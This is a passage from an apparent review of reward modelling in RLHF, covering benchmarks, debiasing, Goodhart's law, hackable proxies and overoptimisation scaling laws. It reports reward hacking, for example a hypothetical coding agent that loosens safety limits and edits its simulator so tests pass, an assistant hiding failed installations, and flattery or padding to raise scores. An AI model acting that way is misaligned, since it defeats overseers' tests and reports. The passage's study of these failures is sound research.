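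A common, mediocre response can delay the policy in learning a rare, excellent one. Suppose the excellent response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The push towards the mediocre response is 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.284, compared with 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016, for the excellent one. The policy therefore moves to the mediocre response first and can stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response a lower score would help the policy find the excellent one sooner.

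Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one if it got half the reward for following either. It could learn both if it was rewarded only for following both.

### How well tests predict the trained policy

The simplest test of a reward model is held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons not used in training in which it scores the chosen response higher. The robots' reward models were 93% to 98% accurate and still produced failures. Tien and colleagues even found cases in which higher held-out accuracy went with worse behaviour.

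Any feature that helps predict the labels can raise held-out accuracy, whether or not it makes responses better. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026), ten language models learned to predict choices in HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset described earlier. Adding each response's length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt and refusal status improved their scores from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a policy can easily increase length and similarity by padding its answers or repeating the user's words, so a reward model that relies more on such features may be easier to exploit.

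Another approach is to make small changes to the prompt. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, collected pairs of similar prompts that need different answers. For example, one prompt asks for the primary colours in additive colour models and the other for those in subtractive models. "Red, green, and blue" is right for the first and wrong for the second. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B gave the right answer the higher score 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, while people were right 82.8% of the time. The same reward models got 75.6% of ordinary held-out comparisons right.

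Shen and colleagues then trained one policy with a standard reward model and another with a reward model that had also been trained on such pairs. People preferred the second policy's answers in 42.2% of cases and the first's in 31.1%. They rated the second policy's answers as more useful but hardly more factual. Training on the pairs had barely changed the reward model's held-out accuracy, so in this case the consistency test was a better guide than accuracy, although the experiment compared only two policies.

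RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is a newer and broader benchmark. It has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users, on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four. Malik and colleagues also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses, and 17 to train policies by reinforcement learning.

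Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models with 13 reward models and used another reward model as the gold reward. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences. The table gives the correlation between each test and later results.

| Test of the reward model | Best-of-n results | Reinforcement learning results |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.87 | Similar policies for scores from 49.8 to 68.5 |
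| Accuracy on training prompts (Shang and colleagues) | – | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 0.26 | 0.37 |

RewardBench 2 scores predict performance well in best-of-n, where every response still comes from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the scores help developers identify poor reward models but not choose among decent ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy because they were built on a different language model from the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

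Shang and colleagues improved the predictions somewhat by ignoring mistakes on responses that score below the policy's average, because training rarely moves the policy toward such responses. The correlations still stayed below 0.4.

Two reward models can have nearly identical benchmark scores but very different effects on the policies trained with them. *R-Align* (2026) compared two AI judges whose scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily during training with either judge, but the quality of one policy's answers collapsed across general questions, science, code and instruction following.

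Benchmarks can contain the same shortcuts as training data. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict the right response. In the safety section, an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds that a response was the right one by up to 161. A reward model could therefore score well on that section by rewarding apologies, without judging how dangerous the request was.

### Separating quality from what accompanies it

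The most direct remedy is to add comparisons that break the link. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. After further training on such pairs, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by 4.7 for lists and 3.8 for flattery, which the models had not been favouring more than people did. Developers therefore need to know which features a reward model overrates before they correct it.

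*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses pairs of equally good responses. If a long answer and a short one tie, training pushes their scores together, which shrinks any bonus for length. The method selects the ties that should most reduce reliance on features like length.

Other methods remove a feature from the reward. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes one called ODIN, which splits the reward into a part for quality and a part for length, then discards the length part before training the policy. Such corrections may not carry over to new data. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a length correction applied to RewardBench 2 raised the correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44 for one model and did not change it significantly for two others.

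Removing one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a leading reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Caveats take up space, so penalising length discourages them. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so testing only that would have missed the problem.

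Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score from a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction to a reward model has worked, even if the true reward of every response is known. Suppose a corrected reward model no longer favours length but still favours confidence. A policy that always writes in the same tone can't exploit this, but a policy that sometimes adds caveats will learn to leave them out. The reward model's benchmark score is the same in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model on at least two policies and measuring length, confidence and flattery in the results. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

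Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, propose a method that doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted features. An ordinary reward model adds up many internal features with positive and negative weights, so large contributions can cancel out in ways that are hard to interpret. Theirs calculates

reward = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

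where θ is how strongly a factor is present in one response and Φ is that factor's weight across all responses. None of these numbers can be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. If a factor that tracks length has a weight of zero, for example, length has no effect through that factor. The model is Bayesian because it learns a probability distribution for each number instead of a single value, which allows for uncertainty about noisy labels.

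With 40,000 training comparisons and a small Gemma model, the method raised the average RewardBench score from 64.5% to 72.5%. On a set of difficult pairs in which the wrong response is longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. But accuracy on those pairs rose only from 34% to about 36%, so the model scored the wrong response higher in nearly two-thirds of them. Pushing weights towards zero mainly removes factors that do little to predict the labels. In the history example, length predicts 90% of the labels, so it could easily remain.

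Duan and colleagues also used the reward model to train two language models and gave them eight standard tests. The first model's average rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, but two tests, of trivia and reading comprehension, accounted for 94% of the gain. The second model's average rose only from 62.1% to 62.3%, while an older method designed to separate length from quality reached 63.9%. These averages are calculated from the individual test results, and the paper prints different baseline averages.

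Two experts then compared the first model's answers to 50 prompts with those it gave before this training. On average, they preferred the new answers 51% of the time and the old ones 31%. One expert's margin was much narrower, at 52% to 42%. Because the experts compared the new answers only with the old ones, the results don't show how much of the improvement any decent reward model would have achieved.

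## Why optimising an imperfect reward can defeat its purpose

No method yet removes every error from a reward model, so it matters how much harm the remaining errors can do. In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in economic policy, where statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

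The law covers several mechanisms. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018:

- In regressional cases, a high score is partly luck. The student with the top mark in one exam will probably do a little worse in the next.
- In extremal cases, the measure works over the usual range but not far outside it. More sleep may go with better health among people who sleep five to eight hours, but not among those who sleep fourteen.
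- In causal cases, the measure and the goal rise together only because both depend on something else, like length and quality in the earlier history answers.
- In adversarial cases, someone with a different aim exploits the measure.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats wordiness, flattery and tampering with evaluators as different ways to exploit the same gap between proxy and true reward.

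### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues set a strict standard for a safe proxy. They call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies A and B,

J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) < J_true(B)

where J is a policy's expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

In one example, a household robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. The rewards are listed in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

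| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Hackable? | Plans ranked the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone above bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom above kitchen alone |

Roughly, a designer can leave details out if all of them together matter no more than any single detail that the proxy includes.

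Even the safe proxies in this table become hackable if the robot can act at random. In the first row, a robot that cleans only the attic every day earns 1 under both rewards. If it instead cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten, its average true reward rises to 1.9 while its average proxy reward falls to 0.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can choose their actions with any probabilities, a proxy reward is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected total.

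Like the earlier proof about honesty and kindness, this one relies on expected reward being linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. Each reward therefore has a constant slope over the space of possible frequencies. Unless one slope is zero or both point in exactly the same direction, some small change in the frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other. Such a change is possible when the policy's probabilities are unrestricted. It is still possible among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, because that set leaves room for small changes in every direction.

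A finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight fixed cleaning plans, does allow an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as at least two policies on the list behave differently.

For a chatbot that answers single prompts, a useful unhackable proxy would have to equal the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant that can differ between prompts. A learned reward model is unlikely to be that accurate. The theorem may not cover real language models, since even billions of parameters can't produce every combination of probabilities over all possible texts. But a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, and a small bonus for padding is enough to cause that.

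A hackable reward will not necessarily lead to hacking, because the definition also counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training may never produce. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing it before release.

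The definition also does not show when the true reward will start to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls overoptimisation an extreme form of Goodhart's law and mentions a geometric explanation. In this explanation, the possible frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each state form a solid with flat faces. Inside the solid, a policy can often improve on both the proxy and the true reward, but at a face it may have to lower one to raise the other.

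Suppose an hour of cleaning is worth 2 in the kitchen and 1 in the attic, but the proxy swaps these values. A robot with one hour a day starts idle and adds time in each room in proportion to its proxy reward. Both rewards rise until the hour is full, with 40 minutes in the attic and 20 in the kitchen, when the true reward is 1.33. The robot can then raise its proxy reward only by moving time from the kitchen to the attic, which lowers the true reward until it reaches 1, with the whole hour spent in the attic.

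### Doing worse than the starting policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that almost no realistic proxy could be unhackable. They also want a definition of reward hacking that excludes absurd proxies. For example, optimising the exact opposite of the true reward makes things worse, but it is hardly reward hacking, because that reward was never a reasonable proxy.

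One definition of reward hacking uses a base policy, such as the language model before RLHF, as its reference point. A reasonable proxy must correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

In one traffic simulation, for example, self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the true goal is to shorten everyone's journeys. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, under normal driving, faster traffic means shorter journeys. But when Laidlaw and colleagues optimised average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the ramps onto the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway moved faster, while the cars on the ramps stayed stuck there.

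A policy can hack a proxy reward even when that proxy correlates very strongly with the true reward. Suppose 50% of a chatbot's replies are helpful, 49.9% are unhelpful and 0.1% invent convincing evidence. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 2. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.98. The table shows how the ideal policy changes as the KL penalty, β, gets weaker.

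| KL penalty β | Replies that invent evidence | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 9.7% | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 97.8% | 1.98 | −0.96 |

At β = 0.25, the true reward is already below its peak, so the policy is overoptimised. It is still better than the starting policy, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking. They would at β = 0.1, where the policy is worse than the starting policy. Under the stricter definition of Skalse and colleagues, the proxy is hackable whatever the value of β.

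Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five environments. In each one, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy without restraint made the true reward much lower.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward, base policy | True reward after optimising the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | −2,280 | −57,380 |
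| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of decisions | −12.3 | −29.6 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Chatbot | Small reward model standing in for a larger one | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards standing where all plants appear watered | 5.9 | 2.4 |

Researchers had already used the first three as examples of reward hacking, so the results show that the definition fits known cases, but not how common such cases are.

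### Rewards that leave out something people value

Many proxy rewards omit something important because it is hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a system optimises such a reward indefinitely.

Suppose a video app affects both engagement and users' well-being, and users' limited time keeps the total of the two at 4 points. Each extra point of either is worth half as much as the previous one, so that

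true value = 2 − 2^(−engagement) − 2^(−well-being)

The app's reward counts only engagement.

| Engagement (the proxy) | Well-being (omitted) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 10 | −6 | −62.00 |

At first the reward works as intended, because the app had too little engagement and could afford to lose some well-being. Beyond 2 points, each gain in engagement does more harm than good, and eventually the harm roughly doubles with every point. If well-being couldn't fall below 0, the app would end up exactly as good as it was at the start. The worst losses happen only when the reward omits a value that can keep getting worse.

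Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version for continuous rewards that increase with each attribute they include but omit at least one that people value. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising such a reward eventually pushes the true value below any chosen level. This holds for every such reward if and only if, for any given level of value, the possible states of the world with at least that much value form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this condition means that any sufficiently large change must be either impossible or bad.

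Diminishing returns, as in the app example, can produce this condition. It can also arise when attributes become harder to raise as they increase. In one of their examples, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, but the sum of their squares is limited, so each further increase in an attribute uses up more of that limit. Whichever two attributes the reward included, optimising it eventually left users worse off than before.

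*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* describes a related proof by Wang and Huang. They showed that an agent optimising a limited set of measures must put too little effort into the aspects of quality those measures omit.

A reward model for chatbots receives the whole reply, so it can take into account any quality that shows in the text. But its input doesn't include what happens afterwards, such as whether the advice worked. Qualities within a reply can also compete for space, as when a length penalty leads a chatbot to drop its caveats.

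A reward can defeat its purpose even if it includes every attribute people value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that increase with each of these attributes but weigh them wrongly against each other. In one example, an AI agent runs a restaurant and is rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some rewards of this kind are highest when the agent serves as many cheap meals as possible and gives up on satisfying customers.

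For the video app, capturing the diminishing returns matters more than getting the weights exactly right. Suppose its reward is well-being plus twice the engagement. Giving up a point of well-being for a point of engagement always raises this reward, so the app goes to the extreme again. If the reward included the diminishing returns and its only error was to count engagement four times too heavily, the app would stop at 3 points of engagement and 1 of well-being. The true value there is 1.38, close to the best possible 1.50.

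Cross and colleagues assumed that the possible combinations of attributes are bounded. They proved that some reward of this kind drives the true value down to a given level exactly when at least one combination that bad cannot gain in one attribute without losing some of another. One such combination is the extreme of the restaurant's trade-off, with the most meals and no satisfaction.

### Rare responses with enormous errors

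In the chatbot example, the policy had to move a long way from its starting point before it did serious harm. But if the reward model makes large enough errors on a few responses, a policy can gain a very high proxy reward while hardly moving.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. Wealth is heavy-tailed because a few people are many thousands of times richer than average, while human height is light-tailed, since nobody is ten times taller than average.

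If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy that has moved K nats can raise its average error by at most σ√(2K). This limit is about half a standard deviation at 0.13 nats and about 4.5 standard deviations at 10 nats.

Now suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², so one response in 100 million has an error above 10,000. A policy could give these responses 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. The KL divergence would be

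0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.00000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.13 nats

but the average score would rise by at least 100. Rarer and larger errors make the same gain even cheaper:

| Errors the policy exploits | Share of responses before | Share after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 nats |
| Above 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 0.13 nats |
| Above 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1% | 0.015 nats |

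Kwa and colleagues proved that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy earns an arbitrarily high reward within any KL limit, however tight. Nearly all of that policy's replies are the same as the starting policy's, so users gain almost nothing from the higher score. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that training achieves nothing useful, not that it causes a disaster. They did not prove that training would find such a policy.

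Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are independent of quality. For example, if quality and error both follow normal distributions with the same spread, half of any increase in score is, on average, a real improvement. Kwa and colleagues proved that with light tails, independence and no upper limit on quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward as far as you like.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three situations. Optimisation stays useful if the true goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail becomes heavier, optimisation first becomes useless and can then become harmful, so that higher proxy scores mean worse results.

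Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal and therefore light-tailed, although the larger model's distribution for random tokens was ambiguous.

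The researchers also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would give the policy a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy, yet raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A policy could gain far more reward at the same KL divergence by choosing better ordinary replies. This is some evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

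If reward errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, overoptimisation should not occur, but experimenters have observed it in RLHF. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are related. Flattery, for instance, can raise a reply's score while lowering its quality.

Their theory also shows how easily independence can fail. Suppose a reward model is right on average at every level of quality, but its scores are exact for very good and very bad replies and noisy for middling ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling replies that were overrated by chance, so stricter selection eventually stops finding the best replies.

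Developers can cap the reward so that no error is enormous, but this can create new faults. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading AI agent. Actual profits are heavy-tailed, so an agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

### Catastrophe from judging only outcomes

Some alarming theorems concern rewards that depend only on outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) contrasts these with rewards for particular actions, such as imitating what a person would do. A reward for curing cancer could lead to a cure that no person would have found, but it does not limit the methods used to find it.

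One definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The upper baseline is the best expected result from a policy that contains no information about the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world much as it was. The lower baseline is the best expected result when a highly capable system optimises a reward unrelated to those wishes. A robot controlled by such a system might rearrange the world to satisfy a random scoring rule. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two baselines.

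Marklund and colleagues then proved that, to keep a highly capable system above the threshold, the reward must contain at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the highest chance that any particular outcome will turn out to be attainable. D is larger when the threshold is further above the lower baseline. Formally, it is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold and one with a probability equal to the lower baseline plus half its standard deviation.

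If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the reward needs at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes. The requirement is so large because the designer has to choose the reward before learning which outcomes are attainable. A system might have to go a billion places down its ranking to reach an attainable outcome, so most of the top billion must be safe.

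Marklund and colleagues give far larger illustrative figures for a coding agent. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and there might be millions or billions of outcomes to specify. Their example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them but could not list every possible trick in advance.

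The weakest part of the argument is its treatment of generalisation. The main proof assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. A second version groups similar outcomes, but still assumes that learning about one group gives no information about the others. People generalise much better. Someone who knows that a blackout in Leeds would be bad doesn't need to be told the same about Bradford. Language models also learn a good deal about what people value from ordinary text, so a much shorter description of those values might be enough.

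The same paper shows that limited capability can make a poor reward useful. If the system optimises gently enough, some reward can lead to results above the upper baseline, however little information it contains about the designer's wishes. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this result Goldilocks' law. In the earlier chatbot example, β = 0.5 gave better results than stronger or weaker optimisation. The theorem proves that a suitable limit exists but doesn't show how to find it.

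In July 2026, Cross and colleagues asked whether testing a reward could rule out catastrophe, which they define as the worst possible outcome. In one example, an AI agent controls two railway switches. Its reward matches human values for three of the four settings but gives the highest score to the setting that makes two trains crash. They proved that when there are finitely many outcomes and people consider none of them perfect, a mistake about a single outcome is enough for catastrophe. In a continuous world, if a test checks only how often and by how much the reward differs from human values, some catastrophic reward can pass it. The proof constructs such a reward by adding a very narrow spike at the worst outcome.

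These results show that catastrophic rewards exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow spike in a reward is unnatural, and they expect most natural rewards that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, called their original approach problematic because the lower baseline depends on what a system with an unrelated goal would achieve. They now compare an agent's performance instead with the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent and with the "orthogonal value", which is the value of a very simple sequence of events unrelated to human wishes.

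In the computer game Minecraft, players may spend years building a city out of blocks. An orthogonal sequence might destroy the city by filling the world with random blocks, or with nothing but air. The resulting world would probably not contain a city that the players hate, so the orthogonal value is far better than the worst possible value.

The definition allows for degrees of catastrophe. Performance is η-catastrophic if it loses at least a fraction η of the difference between the value without the agent and the orthogonal value. In a simple grid world, these values are 7.8 and 0, so any performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase also does some harm, but it loses only a tiny fraction of the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition cannot distinguish such minor harm from catastrophe because it uses only one reference point. The new definition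 does not predict how often catastrophes will happen.

### How well the assumptions fit current training

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem and the information theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* both assume a fixed objective. A standard RLHF run usually meets this assumption because engineers fit the reward model first and don't change it while the policy trains. The assumption fails over longer periods because developers gather new comparisons and revise the reward for later versions. The endless Pong rallies in Christiano and colleagues' early experiments appeared in a variant that collected no new comparisons during training.

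The assumption that nobody intervenes is only partly true. A standard run has no automatic way to correct the reward, but engineers can watch the policy's outputs and stop training. In the video app example, they could reward engagement until it reaches 2 points and then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that regular updates like this can guarantee improvement in their model, provided that people know which attributes currently matter most and the system does not waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or stop them from changing its objective. If the system can destroy an omitted value for almost no gain, the only safe choice in their model is to switch it off immediately.

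People also have to notice the problem before they can correct it. An assistant that hides failed installations may appear to be improving, and engineers would then have no reason to stop training.

Current training clearly fails to meet the assumption of near-perfect optimisation. KL penalties and early stopping keep the policy away from the proxy reward's optimum, and reinforcement learning seldom finds the best policy anyway, so theorems about unlimited optimisation are poor predictors of what a particular training run will do. The run can still be unsafe, because the true reward can start to fall long before the policy reaches that optimum. The result on hackable rewards doesn't assume good optimisation.

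Developers also usually freeze a model's parameters before deploying it, so it is no longer trained towards the reward. Marklund and colleagues note that a frozen model might still behave as if it were pursuing an outcome, and they leave open the question of when frozen models are safe.

Outcome-based rewards fit some kinds of training better than others. A chatbot's reward model scores the text of a reply, so training does not directly reward the policy for changing anything outside the conversation. An agent rewarded when a program passes its tests is closer to the setting the theorems describe, especially if the agent can edit the tests.

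## What happens to quality as optimisation increases

To find out how long a particular training run can safely continue, researchers optimise a reward to different degrees and have people, or a model standing in for people, judge the results. Developers can't work out this limit from theorems about imperfect rewards.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, with KL penalties of various strengths, and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' approval fell behind the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. Optimising ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, made quality peak sooner and at a much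 lower level than optimising the reward model did.

### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing the whole rise and fall in quality takes more human judgements than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the labellers with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. A policy generated pairs of responses, and the gold model scored both and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for testing. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

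*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains why the gold model is much larger than the proxies. Human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture completely, and a small network has similar trouble imitating a large one.

In these experiments, gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for each optimisation method, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

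best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Gold reward starts at zero and is measured in standard deviations of the gold model's scores. α determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β determines how strongly further optimisation reduces it. This β is a fitted number, unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.

Suppose α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 for best-of-n. At 9 nats, d is 3 and the gold reward peaks at 3 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.9. At 36 nats, d is 6 and the gold reward has fallen back to zero. The table also includes an illustrative curve for reinforcement learning, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, which peaks at about the same height.

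| KL divergence (nats) | Responses per prompt that best-of-n needs | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 150 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 36 | 12 quadrillion | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 148 | – | – | 0.00 |

In practice, best-of-n sampling won't reach the largest drops in quality, because the number of responses it needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit. Each update starts from the policy the previous one produced, so without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

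Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats. They then tested it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and it predicted the result well. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable at low divergences, since it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start.

KL divergence is a good measure of how much optimisation has happened within one method, but a poor one for comparing methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

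Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality only slow the rise in gold reward, so they can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as answers much longer than any it was trained on.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies led to higher peaks and slower declines. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy size, while β shrank as the proxy grew. In the illustrative curve, cutting β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.55.

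The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

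With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped if the comparisons were new. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once did not raise the gold reward, while training once on 8,000 raised it substantially.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, proposes one. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K nats, the gain in gold reward can be at most

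σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of gold rewards and p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. The part with K is the σ√(2K) limit from the previous section, applied here to quality instead of error. The part with M has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and contain no information about any others, so no policy can expect to do better than the best of those 2M. For normally distributed rewards, the best of N draws is on average about σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

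This ceiling rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 1 and no limit on K, it is 4.17σ for 3,000 comparisons and 5.16σ for 300,000, about 24% higher. Another 24% would take around 340 million comparisons. The formula implies that a KL budget should grow in line with log M, because a larger budget doesn't raise the ceiling once data is the tighter limit.

The proof assumes that the reward of one response gives no information about the reward of another. Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, so the exact ceiling means little, and the main support for the formula comes from experiments. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. For each proxy, they selected the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest gold reward at any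 n.

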